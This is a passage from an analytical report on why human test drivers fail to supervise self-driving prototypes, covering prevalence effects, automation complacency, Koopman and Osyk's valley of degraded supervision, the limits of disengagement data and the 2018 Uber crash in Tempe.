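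This result depends on how much worse a miss is than a needless takeover. A miss can kill a pedestrian, whereas a needless takeover often loses little more than some test data. When one event in 10,000 is a failure and a miss is 9,999 times as bad as a needless takeover, the best hit rate returns to 93%. If a miss is a million times as bad, the best hit rate is 99.9%. Missing half of the failures is the best policy for this driver only if a miss is about 110 times as bad as a needless takeover, which is far too low a ratio for an error that can kill.

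With the extreme caution in the last row, the driver would take over at about half of all harmless events. That would make testing nearly impossible and also unsafe, since sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision. Better perception would help more than further caution. With a d′ of 5 and the same penalties for misses and false alarms, the driver would still catch more than 99.9% of failures but take over at only about 6% of harmless events.

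The percentages are illustrative. Buser found that the equal-width assumption does not suit X-ray screening, because screeners' impressions of dangerous bags vary more than their impressions of harmless ones. The assumption would imply that screeners became more perceptive when threats were rarer, which Buser considers implausible. Nobody has established the corresponding curves for test drivers. A drive also does not divide neatly into separate events, so any value of p depends on what one counts as an event.

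People take the consequences of a miss into account, but only partly. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* reports that people found rare targets faster and more accurately when the rewards for different targets were unequal than when they were equal. But when reward and prevalence conflicted, prevalence had the stronger effect. Reminding drivers how serious a miss would be may therefore counteract some, but probably not all, of the reluctance that rarity produces.

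### Trust that grows with success

The prevalence effect would occur even if the observer had no opinion about the machine. Someone who supervises the same automation for weeks also forms a belief about how well it works, and that belief affects where and how often they look.

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, used a simplified flight simulation to test how consistent reliability affects monitoring. Participants did a tracking task and managed fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with faults on a set of engine gauges. Sometimes the automation failed to correct a fault, and the participant had to notice and step in. The automation stayed equally reliable throughout for some participants and alternated between high and low reliability for others. Participants with consistent automation caught far fewer of its failures.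 However, people monitored the gauges well when that was their only task.

Real supervisors may encounter one failure in a very long time, so Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) studied a single failure within a half-hour session. People who had several tasks at once, or only a simple display to watch, were more likely to notice the failure if it came in the first ten minutes than in the last ten. Those whose only task was to watch the more complex engine gauges did equally well in both periods. Bailey and Scerbo (2007) then studied more reliable automation and found that higher reliability led to poorer monitoring of demanding displays.

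Test drivers resemble the participants who had only one task, because AVSC gives them no duty but safety while the automated driving system is driving. This should protect them somewhat, but a phone can still draw their attention from the road, much as the fuel task drew participants' attention from the gauges. A company that also asks its drivers to log data or operate a screen puts them in the condition where Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found the worst monitoring.

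A meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) found that more automation generally improved performance while it worked, but left people worse at coping when it failed. In *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects*, Vu, Haase and colleagues (2025) reviewed 52 papers and similarly concluded that higher levels of automation reduce workload, but that people know less about what is going on and are more likely to miss failures. Both findings concern how much of the task the machine does. A prototype that improves from month to month does the same task more reliably, so these findings are only indirect evidence about how well its driver monitors it.

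People can respond to successful automation by intervening too often rather than becoming passive. Vu and colleagues describe a laboratory experiment in which people supervising automation far more capable than themselves felt that they contributed too little, which could lead them to intervene more than necessary. Some test drivers may likewise take over because they want to be useful. In a company's records, this could look like vigilance even if the drivers are no better at recognizing real failures.

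### Whether checking less is a mistake

Moray and Inagaki (2000), in *Attention and Complacency*, objected to how researchers used the word "complacency". Checking a reliable system infrequently can be rational, because attention is limited and other things need it more. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, so a missed failure does not prove complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out how often the person should have checked and show that they checked less.

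A simple model illustrates the objection. Suppose each check costs k, failures occur at a rate λ, and an unnoticed failure costs h for every unit of time it lasts. Someone who checks at intervals of T pays k/T per unit of time for checking. A failure waits T/2 on average before the next check, so failures add a cost of λhT/2. The total is lowest when:

T = √(2k / λh)

If failures become 100 times rarer, the best interval between checks becomes ten times longer. Checking less often makes sense for something like a warehouse freezer, whose contents spoil slowly when it breaks. A night guard who checked a dependable freezer every minute would waste time.

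The model does not fit a car in traffic, where a failure does most of its harm at once. If a failure leaves three seconds to act, a driver who glances at the road every ten seconds catches at most about 30% of such failures, however rare they are. Checking every 20 seconds halves that to 15%. To catch nearly all of them, a driver must look at least every three seconds, which is close to watching continuously.

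In Moray and Inagaki's argument, attention is scarce because other tasks need it. A test driver has no other task, so the company loses nothing when the driver watches the road for the whole shift. But watching takes effort and is boring, and people outside the car bear much of the risk if the driver misses a failure. A driver who considers only their own interests may therefore rationally check less than the public would want.

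Moray and Inagaki's demand for better evidence is still reasonable. A company can learn little about whether a driver has become complacent from one missed failure or from a long period without an incident. It would learn more by measuring how often and for how long the driver looks away from the road.

### What a clean record can show

The case for checking less also assumes that the supervisor knows the system is reliable, but personal experience is much weaker evidence of this than it seems. If the chance of a dangerous failure is q per trip, the chance of completing n independent trips without one is (1 − q)ⁿ. For small q this is close to e⁻ⁿᵠ, which falls to 5% when nq is about 3. So a driver who has seen no dangerous failure in n trips can conclude with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about 3/n per trip.

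After 300 clean trips, the true failure rate could still be as high as one in 100 trips. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 would take a driver 30,000 clean trips, or 15 years at ten trips a day and 200 working days a year. The calculation also assumes that the car and the conditions stay the same. A software update can introduce a new kind of failure, and driving in a new district can reveal a fault that earlier trips didn't trigger, so the earlier trips become weaker evidence whenever the car or the conditions change.

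A company can pool the records of all its drivers and reach a useful bound on the failure rate much sooner than one driver could. But a driver's feelings about the car depend less on that bound than on the hundreds of uneventful trips the driver has seen, which are vivid and recent.

Repeated success can also remove the differences between drivers that a company looks for when hiring. Suppose a wary candidate expects a dangerous failure on one trip in ten, as firmly as if they had seen one failure in ten trips. A confident candidate expects one in 100, as if from one failure in 100 trips. Each then supervises 500 trips without a dangerous failure and adds them to the total. The wary driver now expects one failure in 510 trips and the confident driver one in 600. The wary driver's estimated failure rate was ten times the confident driver's at the interview and is now about 18% higher.

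A stubbornly wary candidate might also expect one failure in ten trips, but hold that belief as firmly as someone who has seen ten failures in 100. After the same 500 trips, this candidate would still expect one failure in 60. The wary and stubbornly wary candidates would give the same answer if asked only how often the car would fail, but an interviewer could tell them apart by asking how much success it would take to change their minds.

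Real drivers do not update their beliefs by this arithmetic, and they might lose their expectation of failure faster or slower. But a driver who never updated it would be ignoring evidence, which is undesirable in someone who has to learn how the car behaves. A driver can instead accept that a failure on this trip is very unlikely and still watch for it because missing it would be serious. In the formula for β, a serious enough miss offsets any degree of rarity. Uneventful trips are good reason to lower the estimate of p, but not to think that hitting a pedestrian would be less serious. AVSC asks for a driver who expects failure, and does not distinguish that belief from a readiness to act as though failure were likely.

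### Drivers who looked at the obstacle and hit it

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, ran three test-track experiments to see how 106 ordinary drivers respond after a short period of faultless automation. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021), in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*, reanalyzed the second and third experiments, which involved 76 of the 106 drivers, and described the procedure in detail.

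Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo on a rural test track in Sweden. The car appeared to drive itself, but a safety driver in the back seat was controlling it. For 30 minutes it followed another car at up to 70 kilometers per hour without a problem. Then the car in front changed lanes and revealed an object in the road, either a garbage bag or an inflatable replica of a stationary car. The object was about 60 meters away, so the participant had about three seconds to react. The participant's car did not brake, steer or give any warning.

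The researchers had told participants to supervise continuously and intervene whenever necessary. They had also explained that the automation had limitations, such as with objects in the lane. Sixteen of the 76 participants received this information in written instructions, and the other 60 received more detailed classroom training. During the drive, participants who looked away from the road too often or for too long received reminders to look ahead. Thirty participants also had to keep their hands on the wheel.

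The reminders kept participants' eyes on the road and hands on the wheel, but 21 of the 76 (28%) still crashed while looking at the object. Keeping hands on the wheel made no clear difference. Some drivers hit the object without ever touching the wheel. Those who crashed were generally slower at every stage, from showing surprise to steering and braking.

Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterward that they had expected the automation to act, and about three-quarters said they had realized too late, or not at all, that they needed to act. Participants also rated how much they had trusted the automation to handle the situation. Only drivers who reported high trust crashed, and high-trust drivers generally responded later than low-trust drivers, if they responded at all. Victor and colleagues conclude that keeping drivers engaged depends on whether they understand the need to act, not just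 on where they look.

This is the most direct evidence that a failure-expecting mindset could prevent crashes, but participants rated their trust and described their expectations only after the event. Drivers who hit the garbage bag may have reported trusting the car because that explained the crash, and those who steered around it may have remembered being more suspicious than they were. Some evidence from before the event is consistent with their accounts. A separate analysis by Tivesten and colleagues, which Pipkorn and colleagues summarize, found three warning signs during the preceding half hour: little attention to the road ahead, a gaze fixed too narrowly on the center of the road, and slow responses to the reminders. Low attention was the most common, seen in 70% of the drivers who crashed.

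The instructions also matter for how a company screens its drivers. All of these participants had heard that the car might not respond to an object in the lane, and many had just taken a class about it. Some still waited for the car to act when an object appeared. Similar job applicants would probably agree that automation can fail, but that agreement is a poor sign that they would expect a failure when an object is in the lane.

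The experiments also tested distrust for only half an hour, so they cannot show whether the drivers who reported low trust would still have distrusted the automation after months without a failure.

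## Why road testing can become more dangerous as the system improves

As a prototype improves, its test driver has fewer failures to correct but tends to miss a larger share of them. Testing becomes more dangerous if the second effect outweighs the first. Koopman and Osyk built their 2019 safety argument around this problem.

In the model, a driver can miss a failure by reacting too late, or by reacting in time but doing the wrong thing. If a driver is late for 2% of failures and mishandles 3% of the rest, the missed-failure rate is about 5%. Multiplying the failure rate by the missed-failure rate only approximates the danger. It counts every uncorrected failure as a mishap, although luck or another road user's quick reaction sometimes prevents a crash, and it leaves out crashes that drivers cause by intervening needlessly.

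According to Koopman and Osyk, a company has to support three claims to show that its road testing is safe: the supervisor is alert and can respond in time, the supervisor handles failures adequately, and the car fails in a way that a human can effectively supervise. Improving the software could make the third claim false, even if it was true of an early prototype.

### Five regions of supervisability

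Koopman and Osyk distinguish five regions, ordered from frequent failures to almost none. In the first, the car starts to run off the road every few seconds. The supervisor should end the test and ask for more development, and Koopman and Osyk assume that no company would take such a car onto public roads.

In the second region, the car fails moderately often but drives acceptably most of the time. The driver has good reason to stay attentive, because another failure is likely within seconds or minutes. The main risks are that the driver responds badly to a failure or eventually gets tired.

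The third region, where failures are infrequent, is the most dangerous. The car still fails often enough to endanger people nearby, but too rarely to keep its driver alert. The driver may lose focus and then respond too late, or respond wrongly because they have lost track of the situation. Koopman and Osyk call this region the valley of degraded supervision.

In the fourth region, failures are so rare that the car is almost safe enough on its own, and even a fairly disengaged driver can correct enough of them. It helps if the system detects most of its own failures and warns the driver early, as designers intend for Level 3 cars. In the fifth region, the car is believed to essentially never fail, and the driver is there in case that belief is wrong. This driver is hard to evaluate because there are almost no failures to respond to.

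In the valley, drivers' supervision has already weakened but the car still needs it. Drivers probably become less reliable all the way from the first region to the fifth, so the valley is not where they perform worst.

### When improvement raises the risk

Suppose an improvement divides the failure rate f by a, while the missed-failure rate m grows by a factor of b. The rate of uncorrected failures changes from f × m to:

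(f / a) × (b × m) = (b / a) × f × m

Risk therefore rises whenever b is greater than a, meaning that the missed-failure rate grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. The hypothetical figures below show both outcomes and count every uncorrected failure as a mishap.

| Miles per dangerous failure | Share of failures missed | Miles per mishap |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 15% | about 6,700 |
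| 100,000 | 50% | 200,000 |

When the car improves from one failure per 100 miles to one per 1,000, the share of failures the driver misses rises from 1% to 15%, so mishaps become 50% more frequent. A company that assumed its driver still missed only 1% would expect one mishap per 100,000 miles and underestimate the risk by a factor of 15. If the car then becomes another 100 times more reliable, the driver misses about 50% of failures, but mishaps become 30 times rarer.

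The share of failures the driver misses cannot exceed 100%, so making the car reliable enough always brings the risk down. In this example, once the car fails less than once per 10,000 miles, testing is safer than it was at the start, even if the driver misses every failure.

The same limit means that the valley most threatens companies whose drivers start out catching nearly all failures. A tenfold improvement in the system can raise the risk only if the driver previously missed less than 10% of failures, because the share missed would have to grow more than tenfold. A driver who already misses half of all failures can at most double that share. Good supervision early in a program is therefore no reason to stop worrying about it, because it has more room to get worse.

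These rates are per mile, and companies may drive many more miles as their cars improve. If the company in the example drives 50,000 miles a year at first, it can expect five mishaps a year. At the final rate of one per 200,000 miles, a fleet driving five million miles a year would have 25.

### Evidence from actual takeovers

Koopman and Osyk illustrate their argument with hypothetical curves, one for easier supervision and one for harder. When supervision is harder, testing passes through a stage in which the prototype and its driver together are less safe than an ordinary driver in an ordinary car. Whether a real program goes through such a stage depends on how steeply the driver's misses rise as the system improves, which can't be determined from hypothetical curves.

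Laboratory experiments don't settle the question either. When Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner made tools 50 times rarer, observers missed 30% instead of 7%, so the total number of missed tools fell. It had to fall, because a 7% miss rate can grow at most 14-fold, which is too little to offset a 50-fold drop in the number of tools. To detect a rise in total misses as failures become rarer, an experiment would need observers who miss very little at first and smaller reductions in how often failures occur.

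Dixit, Chand and Nair (2016), in *Autonomous Vehicles*, analyzed the reports of companies that tested in California between September 2014 and November 2015. Test drivers at Google and Mercedes-Benz took control an average of 0.83 and 0.84 seconds, respectively, after the car alerted them to a failure. Reaction times at both companies lengthened as test miles accumulated, which Dixit and colleagues attribute to growing trust. The correlations were only 0.16 and 0.12, so mileage accounted for less than 3% of the variation. The reports also contain no measure of trust, and routes, drivers and software may have changed over the same months.

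The comparison between the two companies does not support the idea that drivers react more slowly when takeovers are rare. Mercedes-Benz's drivers had about 980 takeovers per 1,000 miles and Google's about 1.1, yet their average reaction times were nearly identical. But these times were measured from the car's alert, so they leave out how long a driver takes to notice that something is wrong. In the valley, the worst failures come without an alert, and these data don't measure how well drivers notice them.

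Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, later published data that come closer to the two rates in the model. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that Waymo's cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with trained operators behind the wheel. For each takeover, Waymo simulated what would have happened if the operator had not intervened, running the same software version from that moment with the recorded sensor data. If the car's simulated path crossed another road user's, Waymo used a separate model to estimate how that person would have braked or swerved.

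According to these simulations, operators prevented 29 contacts with other road users, or about one per 210,000 miles. Another 17 contacts actually occurred during the supervised driving. In most of them, another vehicle hit Waymo's car from behind, which the operator probably could not have prevented and which may not have involved any failure by the car. These figures therefore don't show that operators missed 17 of 46 failures, or 37%. Schwall and colleagues describe the simulations, which used Waymo's proprietary models of human behavior, as informative but not definitive.

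The data therefore indicate roughly how often Waymo's operators prevented a contact, but not what share of dangerous failures they missed. To test Koopman and Osyk's curve, a company would need to measure that share repeatedly as its software improved.

### Why disengagement counts are a poor substitute

Much of the public data on prototypes consists of disengagements, which are switches from automated to manual driving. California's definition, quoted in *Developing IncidentUI* (2023), covers cases where the technology fails or where safety requires the test driver to take immediate control. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) treats the rate of these events as representative of the system's reliability.

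Disengagement rates have fallen. Google's fell to about 0.18 per 1,000 miles by the end of the period Dixit and colleagues studied. By 2019, the lowest rate any manufacturer achieved in California was 0.076 per 1,000 miles, or one every 13,000 miles, according to *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021).

Companies can use such trends to plan their testing. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2020) applied software reliability growth models to 528 disengagements that Waymo reported over 51 months. These models assume that developers try to fix each fault when a failure reveals it, and forecast the next interval between failures from the past ones. Most of the models were consistently too optimistic or too pessimistic. After the researchers corrected for this, the more accurate forecasts gave a median distance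 of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement.

Many disengagements are not dangerous, so a forecast of the next one doesn't predict when the next dangerous failure will happen. Schwall and colleagues simulated what would have happened if the drivers had not taken over, and more than 99.9% of cases ended without contact. They predicted 29 contacts, which implies more than 29,000 takeovers in the year.

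The proportion also depends heavily on which takeovers a company counts. Schwall and colleagues included every takeover. In the earlier California reports, Google included only the 69 manual takeovers that it judged necessary for safety. Its simulations indicated that 13 of these, about one in five, would otherwise have ended in a collision. Google considered the other 56 safety-critical too, because the car had, for example, failed to perceive a traffic light or yield to a pedestrian. A takeover can therefore correct a serious error even if no collision was about to happen.

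More seriously, the disengagement count omits any failure that neither the car nor the driver recognizes. In the hypothetical example, the driver at first corrects 99 failures per 10,000 miles and misses one. When failures become ten times rarer, the driver corrects 8.5 and misses 1.5. Disengagements fall almost twelvefold, which overstates the tenfold improvement in the software, while mishaps rise by half.

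The number of takeovers can fall even if the car does not improve. A driver who starts missing 15% of failures instead of 1% makes about 14% fewer necessary takeovers. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* also warns that disengagements may decline because drivers trust the car more, with no change in the system.

A lack of trust can also inflate the number of disengagements. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a study in which disengagements initiated by the car fell while the rate of those initiated by the driver remained high, and interprets this as a continuing lack of trust. Dixit and colleagues found that months with more automatic disengagements per mile also had more manual ones, with a correlation of 0.73. They suggest that drivers who see the system disengage may trust it less and take over more readily. But difficult routes or bad weather could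 increase both kinds of disengagement without any change in trust.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, conclude that treating the disengagement rate as a measure of safety is wrong and potentially dangerous. Doing so gives companies an incentive to improve the number instead of the car. A driver who knows that management wants a low number may also hesitate to take over. Zhao and colleagues argue that to use disengagements properly, a company would have to account for how the driving software, the driver's ability to supervise it and any separate safety systems change together. They expect better software to make drivers less able to intervene when needed, because drivers will be less aware of the situation and less ready to believe that the car needs help. This agrees with Koopman and Osyk's view and, like theirs, is an argument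 rather than a measurement.

### Supervising a better car more closely

Koopman and Osyk conclude that companies should revisit their safety argument as failures become rarer, and should supervise more rigorously as a prototype goes from immature to moderately mature. They consider relaxing supervision at that point a dangerous mistake, though it may seem natural. The need for extra rigor decreases only when the car without a supervisor begins to approach the safety of an ordinary human driver.

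In the example, at one failure per 1,000 miles, the company has to keep the missed-failure rate at or below 10% to prevent mishaps from becoming more frequent. To gain the full benefit of the better software, it has to keep the rate at 1%, even though the driver now encounters a tenth as many failures.

Software updates can also add risk. Zhao and colleagues point out that an individual update can make the software less reliable even if the general trend is toward reliability. But a driver's habits come from experience with earlier versions. Suppose the car in the example has reached one failure per 100,000 miles and its driver misses half of them. If a faulty update causes one failure per 1,000 miles and the driver does not immediately become more alert, there will be a mishap every 2,000 miles. That is five times the rate at the start of the program, when the software was much worse. A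 company should therefore tighten supervision after an update even if the previous version had an excellent record.

*Safety Drivers for Robocars*, a 2018 blog post, takes a more favorable view of road testing. It says the car's and driver's errors should be reasonably independent, or even offset each other, because a complex situation may cause the car to make errors but make the driver more careful. If a driver is inattentive 10% of the time overall but only 2% of the time at busy junctions, and the car fails only at busy junctions, the driver will miss about 2% of failures through inattention. But this helps only when the situation looks difficult to the driver, who is least likely to be ready for a failure on a clear, quiet road.

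This independence also concerns individual moments on the road, whereas Koopman and Osyk discuss how a driver changes over months. Both effects can occur together, and the post itself accepts that drivers become more complacent as the car improves. It suggests there may be a "valley of danger", in which a car is good enough to cause complacency but not good enough to drive unsupervised. It gives cruise control as an example of a system outside the valley, because drivers have to adjust it so often that they stay alert. It recommends monitoring drivers and putting two people in the car if a prototype is in the valley.

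The clearer disagreement is about how much risk the public should accept. According to the post, testing is acceptable if the car and its crew together are about as safe as an ordinary driver, since people already tolerate the danger of pizza deliveries and teenage learners. By that standard, a company could let supervision weaken somewhat as long as the combined risk stayed low enough. This would be difficult to prove, as the post partly acknowledges. It gives the human rate as about one injury crash per two million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a car and its crew do better, a company would need about six million miles without an injury crash, roughly what Waymo's operators supervised around Phoenix in a year. The software and the quality of supervision would also have to stay the same throughout, but both are likely to change during a test program.

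## The Tempe crash and other failures of test-driver supervision

On the evening of March 18, 2018, a prototype self-driving car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and the test driver, whom Uber called a vehicle operator, was looking down. This is probably the best-documented failure of a test driver's supervision, because cameras recorded both the road and the driver. The main account is the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is an independent US agency that investigates accidents to determine their probable causes, not to assign blame.

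### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own sensors and software. It was on its second lap of an 11.2-mile test route, traveling at about 45 miles per hour on a dry road with street lighting. The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between classifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle and other, and after each switch it stopped using her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. Uber's engineers had also not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

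The software registered an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber let the system use. For such emergencies, Uber had programmed a one-second pause, which reduced braking for false alarms and gave the operator a chance to take over. After the pause, with 0.2 seconds left, the system sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually.

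Uber had also disabled Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the two companies' radars could interfere with each other. This left the operator as the only remaining safeguard. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming that its sensors worked ideally. Its emergency braking avoided hitting her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three.

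About six seconds before impact, the operator looked down toward the bottom of the center console, where she had put her phone. She looked up about one second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. She had looked down there for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads, or nearly 11 of 31.5 minutes. Her longest look lasted 26.5 seconds, on the same stretch of road one lap earlier. At the speed limit, a car covers a third of a mile in that time. According to records from the content providers, her account streamed a television show continuously from 9:16 to 9:59 p.m. The crash happened at 9:58.

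NTSB also estimated that an attentive driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking in time to stop. The car was leaving a curve when it detected her. Drivers in a curve don't usually scan beyond their own side of the road, so even an attentive one might not have noticed her until the road straightened, 3.9 seconds before impact. Stopping from 44 miles per hour would have taken 2.1 seconds at maximum braking, which leaves a little under two seconds to respond, or 3.5 seconds counting from the car's first detection.

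The driver probably had somewhat longer than that. Subtracting the stopping time would be right only if the car kept its full speed while braking, but a car that brakes steadily to a halt covers half the distance it would at full speed. The Volvo could stop from 44 miles per hour in about 70 feet, and it was still farther than that from Herzberg until roughly a second before impact. A driver could therefore have started braking about a second later than the NTSB's figures imply and still have stopped in time.

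How soon a driver would have seen Herzberg is less certain. Four nights later, a police officer driving the same car could see a colleague in dark clothing with a bicycle from 637 feet away, but the officer was looking for a pedestrian and driving at 5 miles per hour. Green concludes in *Death By Uber 4*, a critique of the investigation, that some normal drivers would have hit her too.

### What Uber's selection could detect

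Uber required applicants to be at least 21, with one to three years of driving experience depending on their age. They could have no more than three minor violations and no major ones in the previous three years, and no serious ones in the previous seven. The criteria did not cover attitude. AVSC's mindset clause added it to the industry's guidance in 2019.

The operator's driving record met these criteria. When she started in June 2017, she had two speeding violations from the previous three years. She also had a major violation under Uber's rules, for driving without a valid license, but it dated from 2008.

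She then completed at least three weeks of training. Uber taught its operators about the system's limitations and had them practice on a closed course with motorized dummies, some of which imitated jaywalking pedestrians. They learned to keep their hands just above the steering wheel and a foot just above the brake. Trainees had to pass a written test and a driving test, and a mentor had to approve them after supervised work on public roads.

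Nothing in her later record pointed to a problem. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, never received a reprimand, and earned a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017. Uber based that reward on professionalism, collaboration and initiative, which a manager could judge without knowing whether she watched the road.

The NTSB ruled out the driver's driving experience, knowledge of the system, fatigue and impairment as factors in the crash, so a stricter test of driving skill would probably not have prevented it. An interview about her expectations might have, but we can't tell, because Uber's criteria did not cover attitude and there is nothing to compare with her later behavior. She could have been properly wary in June 2017 and become less so over the next nine months.

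Her experience would have encouraged her to trust the car. But even if all 73 of her trips were free of dangerous failures, they could rule out only a failure rate above about one in 25 trips, at 95% confidence. Uber's wider record was also reassuring. In the 18 months before the crash, its fleet had 37 crashes and other incidents in autonomous mode. In 33 of them, another vehicle hit the test car. The automated system drove into something only once, when it hit a bent post that stuck out into its lane.

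### How Uber supervised its operators

When the operator began training, Uber put two people in each car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road. The other, the event tagger, sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, followed the car's path and noted unusual events. In September and October 2017, Uber combined the two jobs. A new tablet had reduced note-taking to one or two taps, and with only one person per car, the company could run more cars. The operator had started as a tagger and began training for the solo role on October 25, less than five months before the crash.

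The NTSB found that this change increased the demands on the remaining operator, who sometimes had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The change also removed someone who could notice a hazard or remind the operator to pay attention.

The change probably weakened enforcement too. Uber had cameras facing its operators, but supervisors rarely checked the video, and usually only after someone reported a possible violation. Uber encouraged operators to report each other, but an operator working alone has no colleague in the car to report violations. Nobody had reported this operator, and NTSB found no evidence that Uber had reviewed any video of her before the crash.

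Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's video checks identified 18 operators who had broken its rule against using phones. Uber fired nine and gave the other nine remedial training, although its policy was to dismiss operators for phone use while driving. The violation rate is unknown because Uber recorded only the checks that found a violation, so it could not say how many checks it had made. Supervisors reviewed few videos, so they probably missed other violations. But suspicion prompted most of the checks, so the operators they checked were probably more likely to have broken the rule than the workforce as a whole.

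Random checks would have taken little effort and given Uber a much better estimate. If operators used a phone on one trip in ten, for example, a review of 30 randomly chosen trips would have had a 96% chance of catching at least one trip with phone use.

Uber suspended public-road testing the day after the crash. It resumed that December on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour and with two people in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. Uber had previously allowed ten hours of driving, but now limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. It also required operators to sign the phone policy separately, kept Volvo's emergency braking on, and programmed its own system to account for jaywalkers.

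These measures apply to the car or to people already on the job, except for pre-employment drug tests, which Uber had not consistently carried out before. The NTSB issued six recommendations after the crash, and none concerned operator selection.

### Lapse of vigilance or broken rule

The NTSB determined that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It called her prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency". It also found that Uber contributed to the crash through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and inadequate measures against their complacency. The other contributing factors were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

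The driver's distraction was not a vigilance decrement, because the television show started about three minutes before the car reached a public road, too early for supervising the car to have tired her. Nor did the rarity of failures make her hesitate after seeing Herzberg, because she was looking elsewhere. She had put her phone within reach before the drive even though Uber prohibited its use.

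The driver checked the car so little that her behavior fits automation complacency, but it is harder to establish that the car's past success was the reason. Bruce Landsberg, NTSB's vice chairman, blamed complacency in a separate statement and pointed to her 73 previous trips. But nobody had measured how much she trusted the car, and NTSB's analysis of her glances covers only the crash trip. Complacency would be a good explanation if she had watched the road closely on her early trips and gradually started using her phone. If she had streamed shows from her first solo shift, boredom or confidence that nobody would check on her would explain it better.

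An event earlier in the trip suggests she relied on the car to warn her. About 19 minutes before the crash, the system alerted her that it was disengaging. Three seconds later she took control, then recorded the event on the tablet and soon switched the system back on. She could evidently respond to an alert, but the system gave her no useful one before the car hit Herzberg.

Because complacency and rule-breaking are different problems, a company that screens only for an expectation of failure could hire a candidate who sincerely expects the car to fail but still uses a phone when bored. It could also reject a candidate who trusts the car completely but leaves the phone in a locker because the company requires it, although this second candidate would have been less likely than the first to behave as Uber's operator did.

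Accounts also differ on what the operator was doing. She told the NTSB that her personal phone was in her purse and that she had been using the tablet just before the crash. The tablet's data showed no such interaction. According to Green, she said she was communicating with Uber's base through Slack, a workplace messaging app, as part of her job. The streaming records do not prove she was watching the show, since a video can play without anyone looking at it. Whatever she was looking at, it kept her from watching the road.

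Green finds it astonishing that the NTSB named the operator as the probable cause, since the NTSB itself reported that humans are very poor at monitoring automation. If her inattention was a predictable result of the job, Green argues, the cause lies with the people who created the conditions of that job. Uber had far more time and knowledge to prevent the crash than she did. Green suggests that investigators tend to call the last human action before an accident its probable cause and treat earlier decisions as contributing factors.

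Green is persuasive about Uber's responsibility but overstates how inevitable the operator's behavior was. Green writes that nobody could watch a monotonous route with focused attention for 73 laps. Experiments support the view that everyone's mind sometimes wanders, but they do not show that everyone will spend a third of a drive looking down at the console. Uber had also trained the operator to monitor the road continuously, which weakens Green's argument that she could have expected a timely request to take over, as in a Level 3 car.

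An employer should expect some of its workers to make mistakes that each of them may be able to avoid. Uber had 254 operators in Tempe. If each had a 1% chance of watching a video at the wheel in a given month, there was a 92% chance that at least one would. NTSB can therefore consistently hold that the operator should have watched the road and that Uber should have planned for an operator who didn't. Still, calling the operator's conduct the probable cause is misleading about what needed to change. NTSB addressed its recommendations to federal and state authorities, an association of motor vehicle officials, and Uber.

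Only the operator faced criminal charges. Prosecutors announced in 2019 that they had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable, and in 2020 a grand jury indicted her for negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Because the case never went to trial, no jury decided whether she had been watching the show or whether an attentive driver would have avoided hitting Herzberg.

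### Google, Waymo and safety drivers in China

Google had encountered the same problem years earlier. Around 2013, it let employees use cars that drove themselves on highways, provided they kept watching the road. John Krafcik, then chief executive of Waymo, the successor to Google's self-driving car project, said in 2017 that employees had napped, put on makeup and used their phones during the trials. The company stopped developing systems that rely on a person to take over and concentrated on cars that need no driver.

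Krafcik's account comes from the company that ran the trials, but he does not say how many people behaved this way. Waymo also had a commercial interest in arguing that full automation was safer than shared control. The participants were employees trying out a product, so professional test drivers might have behaved better.

In June 2018, three months after the Tempe crash, a professional test driver for Waymo reportedly fell asleep on a California highway while alone in the car, about an hour into the trip. The driver touched the accelerator, which turned off the automated driving system and triggered an alert. The driver did not respond, and the car hit the median. These details come from press reports citing unnamed people, not from an official investigation, so the case is less well established than Tempe. If they are accurate, expecting the car to fail would have done little to keep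 the driver awake, but a second person in the car could have woken the driver.

Researchers interviewed 26 safety drivers in China for a study presented in 2023 at CHI, a conference on human-computer interaction. The drivers described how they coped with defective software and adjusted their view of the car as they worked with it. They also felt that they bore risks created elsewhere in the industry and had limited opportunities to develop in the job. Interviews cannot establish how often these drivers missed a failure. But if their view of the car kept changing at work, an assessment of that view at hiring would soon have been out of date.

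### Robotaxi safety monitors in 2025 and 2026

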